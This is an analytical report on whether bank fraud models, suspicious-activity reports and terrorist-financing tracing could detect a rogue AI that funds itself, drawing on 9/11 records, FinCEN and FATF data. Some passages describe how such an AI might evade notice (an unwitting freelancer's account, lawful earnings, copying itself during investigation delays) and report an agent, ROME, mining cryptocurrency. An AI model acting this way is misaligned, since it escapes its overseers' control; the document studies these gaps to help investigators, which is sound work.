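The most detailed recent results come from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026). The HKMA regulates the city's banks and is urging them to use more AI. Its case studies rely on the banks' own figures and omit how many money mules the banks missed.

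One digital bank started with a single mule account and looked for other accounts that shared its features. It found the same unknown person in the facial-recognition records of several account holders, which suggested that one controller was running them all. The bank also compared the backgrounds of customers' photographs, and in one instance details such as similar furniture linked more than 200 accounts. It trained a model to spot these backgrounds when people applied for an account. The bank says that it now detects 30% more mule accounts, and that alerts from transaction monitoring have fallen by 25% because fewer mules open accounts.

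A large bank used a model to look for shell companies that were moving money from scams. The model gave a high risk rating to a group of business customers that the old rules had rated as medium risk. The bank investigated 70% of these customers and closed the accounts of 40%. The case study doesn't make clear whether the 40% refers to the whole group or only to those investigated. In the second case, the bank removed 28% of the group.

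These methods would work best on an AI that recruited many people and moved money quickly through their accounts. A single freelancer who held an AI's earnings and paid for its servers would have a genuine photograph and no suspicious link to other customers.

### Labels from past cases

Fraud models learn from labels, which record whether past payments were fraudulent. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018), a study of Microsoft's online sales, explains that a common source of labels is the chargeback, in which a cardholder disputes a payment and the issuing bank takes the money back. Chargebacks are slow because people need time to notice the payment and complain. A firm that trains its models on last week's payments may therefore count frauds that nobody has reported yet as honest payments.

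Fraud labels often arrive soon enough to be useful. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured the delay on a working system. Only 1% of compromised cards were out of use within an hour of the first fraud, but a large majority were within a week to ten days. More than 90% of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day, so the bank could look for a suspicious sequence before the cardholder complained. Some problems take much longer to confirm, in some cases six months or more, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

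Labels are scarcer for card tests and fake accounts than for ordinary card fraud. Card networks don't tell Stripe which payments were tests, so the company had to develop its own way of labelling them. *FPR Estimation for Fraud Detection in the Presence of Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2023) points out that a fake account may do nothing suspicious for weeks. If its owner abandons it, the firm may never have enough evidence to close it and may wrongly record it as honest.

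Firms that fight card testing and fake accounts get much better feedback than banks looking for money laundering. Attacks happen every day, and victims have a reason to complain. Moving laundered money between accounts may not cause a loss that anyone notices, and a bank that reports the transfer may never learn whether it was right. One global bank in the HKMA's case studies says that its AI system cut false positives by 60% and found two to four times as much suspicious activity. But the bank's own staff largely decide what counts as suspicious. If they habitually overlook one kind of laundering, a model that learns from their decisions is likely to overlook it too.

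Of the three test cases, only the stolen-money case would reliably produce labels from victims. In the earned-money case, the AI's clients receive the work they paid for and have nothing to dispute. In the authorised-account case, the operator might complain about a strange purchase if they noticed it, but the bank's records would show that the operator's own agent had made the payment with valid credentials. A few such complaints, mixed with ordinary disputes about refunds and forgotten subscriptions, would be a poor training set.

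In the stolen-money case, the labels come from chargebacks, which record that a payment was fraudulent but not who or what made it. Suppose a model is trained on 100,000 stolen-card payments, of which a rogue AI made 50. The model may become very good at blocking payments like those 50, but it can't learn from these labels to separate them from the other 99,950.

### Finding the campaign and finding its controller

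Stripe can stop a card-testing campaign without knowing who is behind it, by recognising that the payments are related and refusing them. For a shop, that solves most of the problem. But if a rogue AI is running the campaign, refusing the payments removes one source of income and leaves the AI operating, perhaps with other sources that nobody has found.

Identifying a controller usually takes different evidence. In the Storm-1152 case, Microsoft's investigators made undercover purchases and reverse-engineered the group's software, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*. They also studied the group's social media pages and payment identifiers, and eventually named three men. The payment records helped only after the phishing emails and complaints had led Microsoft to the group, so investigators used them to trace it after the fact. About ten months passed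 between the researcher's first suspicion and the seizure of the websites.

Storm-1152 also had customers, which made it easier to investigate than a rogue AI might be. It advertised openly, published video tutorials and offered a support chat. An AI that created fake accounts for its own use would not need to do any of this.

Arkose Labs concluded from how quickly Storm-1152 adapted to new defences that many of its attacks used AI, but people still ran the business. An investigator who found the same signs in a rogue AI's campaign would reasonably expect to find people behind it too. The Hong Kong digital bank could add a face to its watchlist, but if an AI were in control, the face would at best belong to a human helper.

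### The accounts nobody found

Most of these success figures are counts of what a firm detected, so they don't measure what share of the total it caught. Suppose the digital bank used to find 1,000 mule accounts a year and now finds 1,300. Its sensitivity has risen from 50% to 65% if it has 2,000 mule accounts in total, but only from 5% to 6.5% if it has 20,000. The number of mules may also have grown, as the bank says it has across the industry, in which case part of the increase in detections would come from having more mules to find.

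A bank can sometimes estimate how many mules it misses by comparing two detection methods. If it identifies 600 mules from photographs and 500 from payment patterns, and 300 are on both lists, the photographs caught 60% of the mules found through payments. If they caught the same share of all mules, there would be about 1,000 in total, and the two methods together would have missed about 200. This assumes the methods make independent errors. The estimate would be too low if careful mules avoided both, and a rogue AI that used an honest person's account would probably be on neither list.

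The price of fake accounts offers a rough check that doesn't depend on the firms' own figures. Most online platforms text a code to new users to confirm their phone numbers, and some suppliers sell this verification as a service. University of Cambridge researchers track the prices on more than 500 platforms, including cash apps and crypto exchanges. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025 one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. When the team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large supplier's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Even with the worse supplier, a working account would cost only about $1.24 at the average US price.

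If platforms reliably stopped fake sign-ups at this stage, sellers would struggle to offer them so cheaply. But the prices cover only the phone check, and a platform may close the account later. They also exclude the cost of getting past identity checks at a bank or crypto exchange, which would be a bigger obstacle for a rogue AI. The Cambridge team suggests using its index to test new policies, since a rule that made fake accounts harder to open should also make them more expensive.

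## How terrorist-financing cases were uncovered

Terrorist financing is a closer parallel than card fraud to an AI that earns its own money. Much of the money behind terrorist plots comes from lawful work, and no victim reports it before the attack, whereas banks learn what card fraud looks like from victims' complaints. Governments have tried hard to detect terrorist financing since 2001, but in the cases with a good public record, investigators nearly always knew of a suspect or an attack before they found a suspicious payment.

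### The September 11 accounts

The attacks of 11 September 2001 left an unusually full financial record. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the US inquiry into the attacks, examined the plotters' bank statements and transfer records and interviewed the FBI agents who had traced the money. The Commission's *The Financing of the 9/11 Plot* estimates that the plot cost between $400,000 and $500,000. About $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' US bank accounts. An early press report on Police1 put the number of these accounts at 35.

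Most of the wired money came from Ali Abdul Aziz Ali, a plotter who worked for a computer wholesaler in Dubai. He made six transfers between April and September 2000, totalling $119,500. The first, of $5,000, went to a San Diego man one of the hijackers had met at a mosque. The FBI concluded that the man had not knowingly helped. Another $5,000 went to New York. The other four transfers, the largest for $70,000, went to a SunTrust Bank account in Florida held jointly by two of the plot's leaders, Mohamed Atta and Marwan al Shehhi. A second plotter sent about $10,000 from Germany. The hijackers brought in most of the rest as cash and traveller's cheques, or drew it from foreign accounts by card.

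The banks saw customers who had opened accounts in their real names, received occasional large sums and spent them in small amounts. The Commission's staff thought this looked normal, especially for foreign students. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who led the plot, disliked the $70,000 transfer because he thought its size would alert the security services. Ali was not worried, because computer companies in Dubai often sent sums that large. He later said that none of his transfers had caused a problem.

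One SunTrust branch became suspicious in June 2001, when Shehhi tried to cash a cheque for $2,180. His identity documents showed different addresses, and staff thought his signature didn't match the one on file. The manager refused the cheque, and the bank warned its other branches to watch the account for fraud. SunTrust did not report him to the government, because it had no evidence of a crime. No financial institution filed a SAR on any of the 19 hijackers before the attacks, and the Commission's staff concluded that, even in hindsight, none should have. *Facilitating Disaster* (2002), a CIA paper republished by The Black Vault, also found that the transactions alone could not have alerted officials or banks.

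This may be slightly too generous to the banks, since a modern monitoring system could easily flag a $70,000 transfer to two students. But an analyst who looked into it would have found that they were paying for flying lessons, which are expensive and legal, and would probably have ended the review.

After the September 11 attacks, the FBI looked for features that might identify similar plotters. The hijackers had arrived at banks in groups, listed their occupation as "student", spent heavily on flight schools and air fares, and received transfers from the United Arab Emirates. The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* points out that this profile might catch an identical plot but would be little help with a different one. A consortium of the largest US banks then spent two years working with government investigators to build a general profile, and concluded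 that it couldn't be done.

### Tracing the money afterwards

Once the FBI had the hijackers' names, it could learn a lot from the same routine records. The exchange house that handled Ali's first transfer had copied his work identity card and noted his mobile number. He used aliases for most of the later transfers, but he left enough personal details for the FBI to connect them to him with help from the Emirati authorities. Investigators also found a receipt in a hijacker's car at the airport for a parcel on its way to the United Arab Emirates. The FBI intercepted the parcel and found a debit card for an account holding nearly $10,000.

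The Commission's account of the plot doesn't include how long it took to trace the network, but some details give an idea. The Emirates froze an account that held about $40,000, including money the hijackers had sent back. The account was still working on 13 September, when Mohammed withdrew about $900 from it in Pakistan. Other leads took far longer. Only after the United States had deported a student did the FBI learn that his traveller's cheques had ended up in a hijacker's account, and he was still answering questions about them in June 2004. By then the government had traced most of the money back to Mohammed but didn't know where he had got it.

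Tracing might also have worked before the attacks. In August 2001 the authorities already suspected two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used their debit cards to pay for hotel rooms. On 27 August Hazmi used his card to buy two tickets for the flight they would hijack. Those tickets, along with shared addresses and accounts opened at the same time, could have led investigators to the other three hijackers on that plane.

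Nobody made that search, and it would have been difficult at the time. An agent would have had to approach thousands of financial institutions one by one and wait for them to find paper records. The FBI later built a list of contacts at financial firms whom it could reach at any hour. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, a law passed after the attacks, the Treasury can also require financial institutions across the country to search their records for a named person. They have two weeks to reply, or sometimes two days in an emergency. In one terrorism investigation, agents found two accounts by ordinary means, and a 314(a) request then turned up 19 more.

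This kind of search needs a name, and preferably a passport number or date of birth. An official at one large financial institution told the Commission's staff that there were 85 Mohamed Attas in New York City alone.

### Cheap plots and ordinary incomes

The men who bombed London's transport system on 7 July 2005 left even less financial evidence. The attack cost about $14,000, according to IEMed's *Le financement du terrorisme* (2018), and an official British report found no evidence that anyone else had given the bombers money. One of them left £121,000 in a bank account, and newspapers speculated that terrorists had paid him. Police reportedly concluded that the money had nothing to do with terrorism and might have come from a relative's attempt at tax fraud. If a bank had flagged the account before the attack, it would have flagged a future bomber because of money apparently unrelated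 to the plot, and an investigator who traced that money might have found only tax fraud.

That account of the London money comes from Oftedal (2015), *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, a study for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. She started with 123 jihadi plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 and kept the 49 best documented, which involved 40 cells. She used court documents and press reports to work out how each cell had raised, moved and spent its money.

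Thirty of the 40 cells had spent less than $10,000 on their plots, including three that had not yet spent anything when the authorities intervened. Only three had spent more than $20,000. These figures are probably low, because they leave out living costs and whatever the foiled cells would have spent later. They are also uncertain, since sources can disagree about the same plot. For example, Oftedal puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings above $20,000, while IEMed puts it at $10,000.

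The most common source of money was the members' own pay, benefits or savings, which 58% of the cells used. Theft and robbery helped fund 28% of the cells, and illegal trade in goods such as drugs and weapons helped fund the same share. About a quarter received support from an international terrorist network, though Oftedal inferred some of that support from training and other contacts. Only two cells got money through Islamic charities, which had been a main target of government suspicion.

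Nineteen cells paid for everything themselves. None of the five cells from before 2002 did so, compared with 44% of those from 2002–2007 and 61% of those from 2008–2013. Oftedal suggests that tighter financial controls may have cut cells off from outside money. If so, the controls also removed international transfers that might have exposed the cells.

Of the self-financed cells, 53% (about 10 of 19) carried out their attacks, compared with 21% (about 4 of 19) of cells with outside support. A gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Self-financed cells were also smaller and planned simpler attacks, so the source of their money may not explain their success. Cells that raised money through crime were not caught more often than the rest. This gives some reason not to assume that a rogue AI would expose itself by stealing, although robbery and drug dealing don't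 trigger a bank's fraud rules the way a hijacked account does.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, collected information from 82 delegations and 842 other organisations for its *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025). The report finds that lone attackers can live on salaries, benefits and family support, and may use a relative's or friend's account. Self-funded individuals carry out most attacks with an ethnic or racial motive, and these attacks often raise few or no red flags. Police usually discover the useful financial information after the attack.

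FATF lists some possible early signs of terrorist financing, such as a sudden change in how a customer moves money or cash deposits that don't fit the customer's known income. Many innocent people would show the same signs after starting a second job. FATF also reports that 69% of the jurisdictions it assessed had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting terrorist financiers. Some plots may therefore have left usable financial clues that nobody followed up.

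### Financial records before an attack

The strongest public claims that financial data helped stop attacks concern the US Treasury's Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which uses records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other international payment instructions. According to Oftedal, the Treasury credits the programme with helping to prevent or investigate several plots. Two of these ended before an attack: the 2006 plot to blow up airliners with liquid explosives and the Sauerland cell's 2007 plot in Germany.

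The claim is hard to assess because the same list includes the Madrid and London bombings, where the data can only have helped afterwards. The list also omits what the data contributed in each case and whether a transfer raised the first suspicion. Oftedal infers that each case must have involved at least one international bank transfer or payment, since the programme could not otherwise have helped.

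The FBI's rapid tracking of suspects has a similar record. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, this tracking located terrorist operatives in a foreign country and prevented attacks there on several occasions, but the staff don't name the cases. They give more detail about another search, in which the FBI received information that potential terrorists had entered the United States and quickly tracked them through their transactions. The suspects turned out not to be terrorists, but the search was still useful because ruling out a false lead frees investigators for other work.

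| Case | What came first | What financial records added |
|---|---|---|
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Attack | Names of the people who sent the money, and accounts abroad |
| Search for Mihdhar and Hazmi, August 2001 | Intelligence | Nothing, because nobody looked; card payments could have located them |
| Suspects said to have entered the US, after 2001 | Intelligence | Quick tracking of people who proved to be harmless |
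| Foreign plots that the FBI helped to stop, after 2001 | Suspects already known | Their location |
| Madrid and London bombings, 2004 and 2005 | Attack | Help with the investigations |
| Airliner plot, 2006, and Sauerland cell, 2007 | Unclear from the Treasury's claim | Unspecified help from data on international transfers |
| Stockholm suicide bombing, 2010 | Attack | Payments of £5,725 to the bomber, for which a court convicted a man in Glasgow |

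None of these cases is known to have begun with a payment that looked suspicious by itself. Other cases may have, but they are less likely to become public than attacks are, because banks' reports are secret and police who stop a plot early have good reasons not to explain how they heard of it. The table therefore can't show how often proactive flagging works, but it does show that the best-known successes of financial intelligence mostly came from tracing payments retrospectively.

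### The dispute over following the money

Peter Neumann, a professor of security studies at King's College London, argued in the *Foreign Affairs* article *Don't Follow the Money* (2017) that the war on terrorist financing had failed. In a reprint, Majalla's *The Problem With the War on Terrorist Financing*, he argued that terrorists raise and move money in many ways that avoid the international financial system, and that banks struggle to pick out suspicious transactions unless someone gives them names. He also argued that by driving terrorists out of the banks, governments have made it easier for them to move money unseen.

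Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer replied in the Washington Institute's *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism* that financial measures are not a cure-all but play a crucial part in a wider security strategy. Danielle Camner Lindholm, who co-wrote a reply summarised by the American Security Project, added that nobody had meant these measures to solve terrorism on their own. In earlier joint testimony to the US Senate, Gorton (2004) and a fellow member of the 9/11 Commission had described measures against terrorist financing as one of many tools. They also said that following the money was a critical part of the campaign against al Qaeda, although the public almost never sees investigators do it.

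The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Neumann and the Commission both say that the government may know who the terrorists are, but the banks generally don't. In a 2018 speech, Neumann accepted that there had been some successes. Bauer and Levitt (2022), in *Funding in Place*, agree that terrorists increasingly raise money locally and that this has led people to question the traditional tools. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether making money scarcer is worth the burden on businesses and aid groups.

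There is some evidence that a lack of money can constrain terrorists. The bombers who attacked the World Trade Center in 1993 couldn't afford a more powerful bomb, according to Oftedal. In nearly a third of her European cases, the cell or its members were short of money. But some of the attacks she studied needed only a knife or an axe, and no financial control could have made those unaffordable. The Commission's staff also thought monitoring deterred open fund-raising and made secret fund-raising riskier, though they admitted that nobody could measure the effect.

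Keatinge's *Identifying Foreign Terrorist Fighters* (2015) examines people who travelled to fight in Syria and Iraq. He wrote it for two research institutes, RUSI in London and the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague. He accepts that banks had mainly been useful after attacks, including the London bombings, but argues that they did poorly at prediction because governments told them so little about what to look for. The Commission's staff had opposed giving bank employees classified intelligence, arguing that it was usually too vague to identify a customer and might harm innocent people. Keatinge replies that banks mostly need current descriptions of how fighters behave, rather than secrets or names. Banks can turn these descriptions into rules for their monitoring systems. He says they also need forecasts of how that behaviour might change.

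His proposal suits foreign fighters better than people who attack at home. A government that knows the usual routes can tell banks to look for distinctive patterns, such as card payments that stop in London and resume near the Syrian border. Someone who spends their wages on a knife leaves no such pattern. The proposal is also hard to apply to rogue AI, because no government yet has a confirmed pattern to share.

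### How far the comparison holds

A terrorist cell and a rogue AI could both be funded by lawful income in an ordinary account, and the payments would not reveal their purpose in either case. The comparison is less reliable for amounts. The hijackers' $300,000 averages about $500 a day between their first US deposit in February 2000 and the attacks, enough to run about 20 AI agents at the earlier figure of a dollar an hour each. Running a thousand agents would use up $300,000 in under two weeks and cost nearly $9 million a year. That is closer to the finances of a whole terrorist organisation, such as al Qaeda, whose annual budget before the attacks was about $30 million.

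A single agent, by contrast, costs as little as a European plot and could run for more than a year on $10,000. Copies that each earned and spent their own money might resemble the regional branches that FATF describes, which raise funds locally and keep going when the central organisation runs short of money. An investigator who found one copy's account would not necessarily find the others.

A larger total isn't necessarily more suspicious. The $70,000 transfer attracted no attention partly because it looked normal for Ali's trade, and a large computing bill looks normal for a software company. A rogue AI has to keep paying, whereas a terrorist cell can stop once it has what it needs, so a monitor gets more chances to notice the AI. But many monitoring systems compare an account with its own past, so after a year of similar bills, the next one would look less unusual than the first.

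A rogue AI's need for computing may help investigators more than the size of its spending. People who plan simple attacks can buy what they need in any hardware shop, or may already own it. An AI has to run on somebody's machines, and if it rents them, the company renting them out has records of the payments and of what the machines are doing.

The comparison's greatest weakness is that terrorism investigators usually have people to start from. In Oftedal's study, nine of the ten cells supported by international terrorist groups included someone who had trained or fought abroad. Such people have passports, travel histories and friends, and governments can put their names on lists. A rogue AI has no name for a bank to search for. If it uses a human's account, that person may have no link to any suspect and may not know that they are helping an AI.

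Investigators might still find a starting point elsewhere. Alibaba's engineers got the first sign that their agent ROME was mining cryptocurrency from a firewall alert, and a similar alert could lead to a wallet address or a customer account. From there, the methods that worked after September 11 could work again. An unwitting helper might also come forward, as the San Diego man did shortly after the attacks.

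Tracing could do more good in an AI case than it did in 2001. The FBI traced the hijackers' money only after they had died in the attack. A rogue AI might still be running and paying its bills after its first harmful act, so even a late trace could lead investigators to the machines it was using. But the AI could keep copying itself while investigators waited for records. If the number of copies doubled every ten days, as in the earlier invented example, it would grow about 2.6-fold during the two weeks that banks have to answer a 314(a) request, compared with about 15% under a two-day deadline.

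Tracing would probably be quickest if the AI was using an authorised account. If the operator's engineers noticed that their agent was starting copies of itself, they would already know which account it used and could ask the bank that same day for its recent payments. If the AI had stolen money, a victim's complaint would at least identify an account that had received it. But if the AI had earned its money through a freelancer's account, the police might have no reason to look up the freelancer's name.

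## What suspicious-activity reports yield and how late official red flags arrive

Firms file millions of suspicious activity reports (SARs) every year. Published figures suggest that these reports mostly help investigations that have already begun. The figures also show that official descriptions of a new crime can reach banks years after the crime starts.

### The number of reports

US firms filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In fiscal year 2024, ten firms filed about 45% of the total, an average of roughly 210,000 reports each (FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*), so those firms' monitoring rules strongly influence what FinCEN learns.

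The United Kingdom's financial intelligence unit received 866,616 suspicious-activity reports between April 2024 and March 2025, according to IPA's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026), a newsletter for insolvency practitioners. Banks sent about 85% of them.

Each EU member state has its own FIU, and national totals can be misleading. Cyprus, with about a million people, received 24,092 reports in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus receives more than 24,000 suspicious financial activity reports in one year* (2026). Banks filed only 597 of these, while crypto firms filed 20,570, largely because firms with a Cypriot licence can serve customers across Europe.

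All these totals count reports, not suspects. A US bank files another report if it sees the same activity continue, so one customer can account for several a year.

### From an alert to a case

The first filtering happens inside the bank, where analysts close many alerts without filing a report, and FinCEN's totals leave these alerts out. Madhu Nadig, whose company Flagright sells software for investigating alerts, says that a significant portion of alerts turn out to be nothing and that alerts are growing faster than the teams that review them (PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* (2026)). He has a commercial reason to say so, but a rough calculation makes his claim plausible. If banks filed a report on one alert in twenty (an invented rate), 4.8 million reports would imply 96 million alerts. At half an hour each, reviewing them would occupy about 27,000 people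 full-time.

A suspicious-activity report on a rogue AI's account might go unread unless someone was already looking for the account holder or had a reason to search for that kind of activity. An officer who searches for a suspect's name sees only the reports that mention that suspect. US agencies searched FinCEN's database 63.9 million times in the 2025 fiscal year, but over 61 million of those searches came from agencies that had connected the data to their own systems, and many of them may have been automatic.

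Cyprus's financial intelligence unit passed on intelligence 572 times in 2025, including 469 times to the police. That is one disclosure for every 42 reports, or 2.4%. But many of the crypto reports concern customers in other countries, whom the Cypriot police would have little reason to investigate. If every disclosure had come from the 1,183 reports filed by domestic firms, the rate would be 48%. The true rate could be anywhere between these figures, and one disclosure may also combine several reports.

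A UK firm can ask for consent before handling money it suspects is criminal. Firms made 57,666 of these requests in 2024–25, and they led to 2,048 measures against assets, such as account freezes, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. That is about one for every 28 requests. The requests are a small and unusually urgent share of all reports, so the rate for other reports is probably lower. They would also be more useful against a rogue AI than ordinary reports would be, because the firm asks before the money moves.

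In the United States, FinCEN counts the suspicious-activity reports (SARs) that named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, including financial crime and international terrorism. The counts for the 2025 fiscal year add up to 20,132, or about 1 in 240 of all SARs filed. The share that helps an investigation must be higher, because these counts leave out the FBI's other programmes and every other agency. A report can also become useful later.

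Even so, the figure gives a sense of what would happen to reports about a rogue AI. In the earlier example of a million accounts, a monitoring system flagged 10,009 of them, and 9 of the flags were correct. If banks reported all 10,009 and investigators picked 1 in 240 at random, they would have about a 4% chance of picking any of the nine. Investigators don't pick at random, but if they start with people they already suspect, they are unlikely to favour an account whose holder has no criminal history.

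### What counts as use by the police

People who defend the reporting system often point out how much investigators use it. The figures from IRS Criminal Investigation, the branch of the US tax authority that investigates financial crime, show how much depends on the meaning of "use". These are shares of the investigations it opened in the 2025 fiscal year:

| Measure | Share of investigations |
|---|---|
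| The main subject appeared in at least one report of any kind | 88.6% |
| The main subject appeared in a SAR | about 71% |
| The investigation began with a report of any kind | 11.7% |
| The investigation began with a SAR | about 10% |

The highest figure, 88.6%, includes currency transaction reports, which US firms must file when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day, whether or not anyone is suspicious. A restaurant owner who banks a lot of cash will appear in many of them. If the tax authority later investigates the owner after a tip from an employee, the case still counts towards that figure.

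The last row is the closest to proactive flagging. For every investigation that began with a SAR, about six others had a SAR but were started by something else. Those SARs may still have been valuable, since they could point to accounts that investigators hadn't known about. The 10% is a share of investigations. Reports far outnumber investigations, so the chance that any one report starts a case is much smaller.

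FinCEN's survey of its users is more favourable, with 86% saying they had used the data to open a new investigation or examination. This is consistent with the tax authority's figures, because an investigator who had handled twenty cases and started one of them from a report could truthfully say yes. About 1,400 people completed the survey, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. People who find the data helpful may well be more likely to answer.

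Agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions for FinCEN's annual awards, and investigators on those cases had reviewed 16,172 suspicious-activity reports (SARs), an average of 437 per case. The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* (2025) collects feedback from British police on how they have used SARs. Examples like these show that reports can help, but because they were chosen as successes, they can't show how often reports help or whether the police would have solved the cases anyway.

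FinCEN wants to show that its data are valuable, and banks, which pay to produce suspicious-activity reports, would like to file fewer, so both have an interest in how useful the reports appear. A fairer study would follow a random sample of reports for several years and record what changed because of each one. To test the reports as an early warning of rogue AI, it should also record how long each step took.

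Faster channels exist for stolen money. When victims of online fraud report a transfer quickly, FinCEN's Rapid Response Program asks financial intelligence units in other countries to help recover it. In the 2025 fiscal year, foreign partners froze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million reported, about half. The program could interrupt a rogue AI that funded itself by fraud, but not one that earned its money.

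### How long official warnings take

Banks base some of their monitoring rules on red flags, the published warning signs of a crime. Red flags are usually published with a typology, which describes the pattern they belong to. If the red flags are published late, the rules based on them and every later step are delayed too.

*Advisories/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* lists many of FinCEN's warnings by date. The table compares the dates of six warnings with the start dates of the patterns they describe. No pattern has an official start date, so the table gives the reason for choosing each one.

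| Pattern | Start date and reason for choosing it | FinCEN's warning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto scam using hijacked Twitter accounts | 15 July 2020, the day of the hijacking | 16 July 2020 | 1 day |
| Evasion of new sanctions on Russia | 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine | 7 March 2022 | 11 days |
| Fraud using deepfakes | February 2024, when Hong Kong police described a $25 million theft by fake video call | 13 November 2024 | 9 months |
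| Ransomware | May 2017, the month of the WannaCry attack | October 2020 | 41 months |
| Fraud involving a Covid tax credit for employers | March 2020, when US law created the credit | 22 November 2023 | 44 months |
| Cross-border payments directed by foreign agents | 2021, the year of the earliest filings that FinCEN counted | 30 October 2026 | 58–70 months |

Different start dates would greatly change some of these gaps. The 41-month gap for ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is too short because criminals used it long before WannaCry made it famous. The 44-month gap for the tax credit is probably too long, since fraudsters probably didn't exploit the credit on its first day. Deepfakes, which are convincing fake images, video or audio made with AI, are harder to date. FATF's *Horizon Scan Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* cites a July 2020 paper in which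 Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assessed how criminals might use them against the financial system. FinCEN's alert came 52 months after that paper.

The "foreign agents" in the last row are intermediaries abroad, not AI agents. They instruct a US money-transfer company to pay someone else, whom they present as a supplier or partner. EconoTimes' *FinCEN Cites $8 Billion in Potentially Suspicious Payment Flows* (2026) reports that FinCEN found over $8 billion in related filings from 2021 to 2025. FinCEN cautions that this total can include lawful payments, failed attempts and money that appears in more than one report. Firms had reported such payments for years before FinCEN published the pattern, though the early filings may have looked unrelated.

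Crypto investment scams have no obvious first case, because they grew out of older romance and investment frauds. The fraudster befriends someone online and persuades them to put money into a fake investment. When FinCEN issued an alert in September 2023, the scam was already common enough that FinCEN called it "prevalent" in the title. A more detailed analysis followed three years later. According to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026), victims often empty their current and savings accounts, then sell investments and draw on retirement funds, and finally borrow. Banks and similar institutions had reported about $6.4 billion in suspected scam activity, and they often saw these steps before the money reached the scammer.

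That finding could help banks protect the victims of a rogue AI that ran such scams, since those victims would empty their accounts in the same way. But establishing the sequence took years of reports about human scammers. Even when FinCEN has warned banks about a pattern, analysing the resulting reports may take years. FinCEN issued an alert on human smuggling in January 2023, and in August 2026 it published an analysis of 67,540 related reports filed since the start of 2023, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

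The two quickest warnings in the table followed front-page news. The slower ones concerned activity that built up through many separate payments or attacks. Six hand-picked examples can't establish a rule, but the difference makes sense. FinCEN could probably warn banks within days if an AI company announced that one of its agents had escaped and was spending money. If nobody had noticed the agent, FinCEN would have to recognise the pattern in the reports, which could take years.

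### What official warnings say about AI

Of several recent studies of AI and financial crime, FATF's horizon scan is the most relevant because countries turn FATF's standards into law. FATF defines AI agents as autonomous systems that can make decisions and act without human intervention, and considers laundering operations that such agents run with very little oversight. In each of the scan's four scenarios, however, the AI works for a criminal. For example, one launderer uses agents to recruit account holders and move money through hundreds of their accounts. FATF also discusses "General AI", a still-theoretical system with broad, human-like reasoning, but is mainly concerned that criminals might exploit it.

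AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence unit, takes a similar view in its May 2026 assessment. PYMNTS quotes AUSTRAC's warning that AI is likely to become an "accelerant" for people who finance weapons programmes. It also quotes the agency's chief executive as saying that criminals use AI to fabricate identities, forge documents and disguise the proceeds of scams. A co-chair of FATF's working group on these risks also describes AI agents as a tool launderers could use, in a personal article for Business Standard (2026).

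*Algorithms of Evasion* (Arnold, 2026), a RUSI paper, comes closest to describing a rogue AI. It examines how states such as North Korea and Iran raise money for weapons and evade sanctions. Human operators give the autonomous agents in the paper their goals, such as moving a sum abroad with the least risk of detection. But Arnold points out that a network of agents might keep running after the authorities arrested its operators, and might even reorganise itself.

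An abandoned network of this kind would be outside human control, even though a person had chosen its goal. Arresting people would no longer stop it, so investigators would have to find its money or its machines. Arnold raises this possibility to explain why the usual methods against criminal networks might fail. He doesn't suggest how a bank would recognise that the operators had gone, and the payments might look the same before and after the arrests.

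None of these discussions covers an AI that gathers money for its own ends. FATF's warning signs for deepfake fraud might still help to catch some rogue AIs. They include several customers using the same device, money leaving an account immediately after it arrives, and high rates of rejected payments. An AI that stole money through a group of accounts could show all three signs, although one that saved its earnings in a freelancer's account might show none.

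### Red flags before the first case

Official typologies usually describe crimes that have already happened, partly because analysts need examples to learn which features the cases share, and need to compare them with innocent customers to learn which features are unusual. The bodies that write typologies are also cautious when evidence is limited. Arnold quotes a 2025 report on sanctions evasion in which FATF declined to draw conclusions about AI because the evidence was "too nascent" and there were few case studies.

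Official bodies can still publish scenarios in advance, as FATF did in its later horizon scan. Some of its scenarios draw on real cases, and others are partly hypothetical. FinCEN has also issued warnings before it could have had many cases to study. In March 2022 it issued an alert about "potential" attempts to evade the new sanctions on Russia, and in May 2026, a month before the football World Cup, it issued a notice about human trafficking at the tournament.

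In both cases, FinCEN applied what it knew about an old crime to new circumstances. It could do the same for a rogue AI that stole money, because the AI would probably need to move the proceeds through accounts much as human thieves do. If an AI earned its money lawfully, FinCEN would have no earlier crime to draw on, and guessed red flags such as heavy spending on computing would also fit many legitimate businesses.

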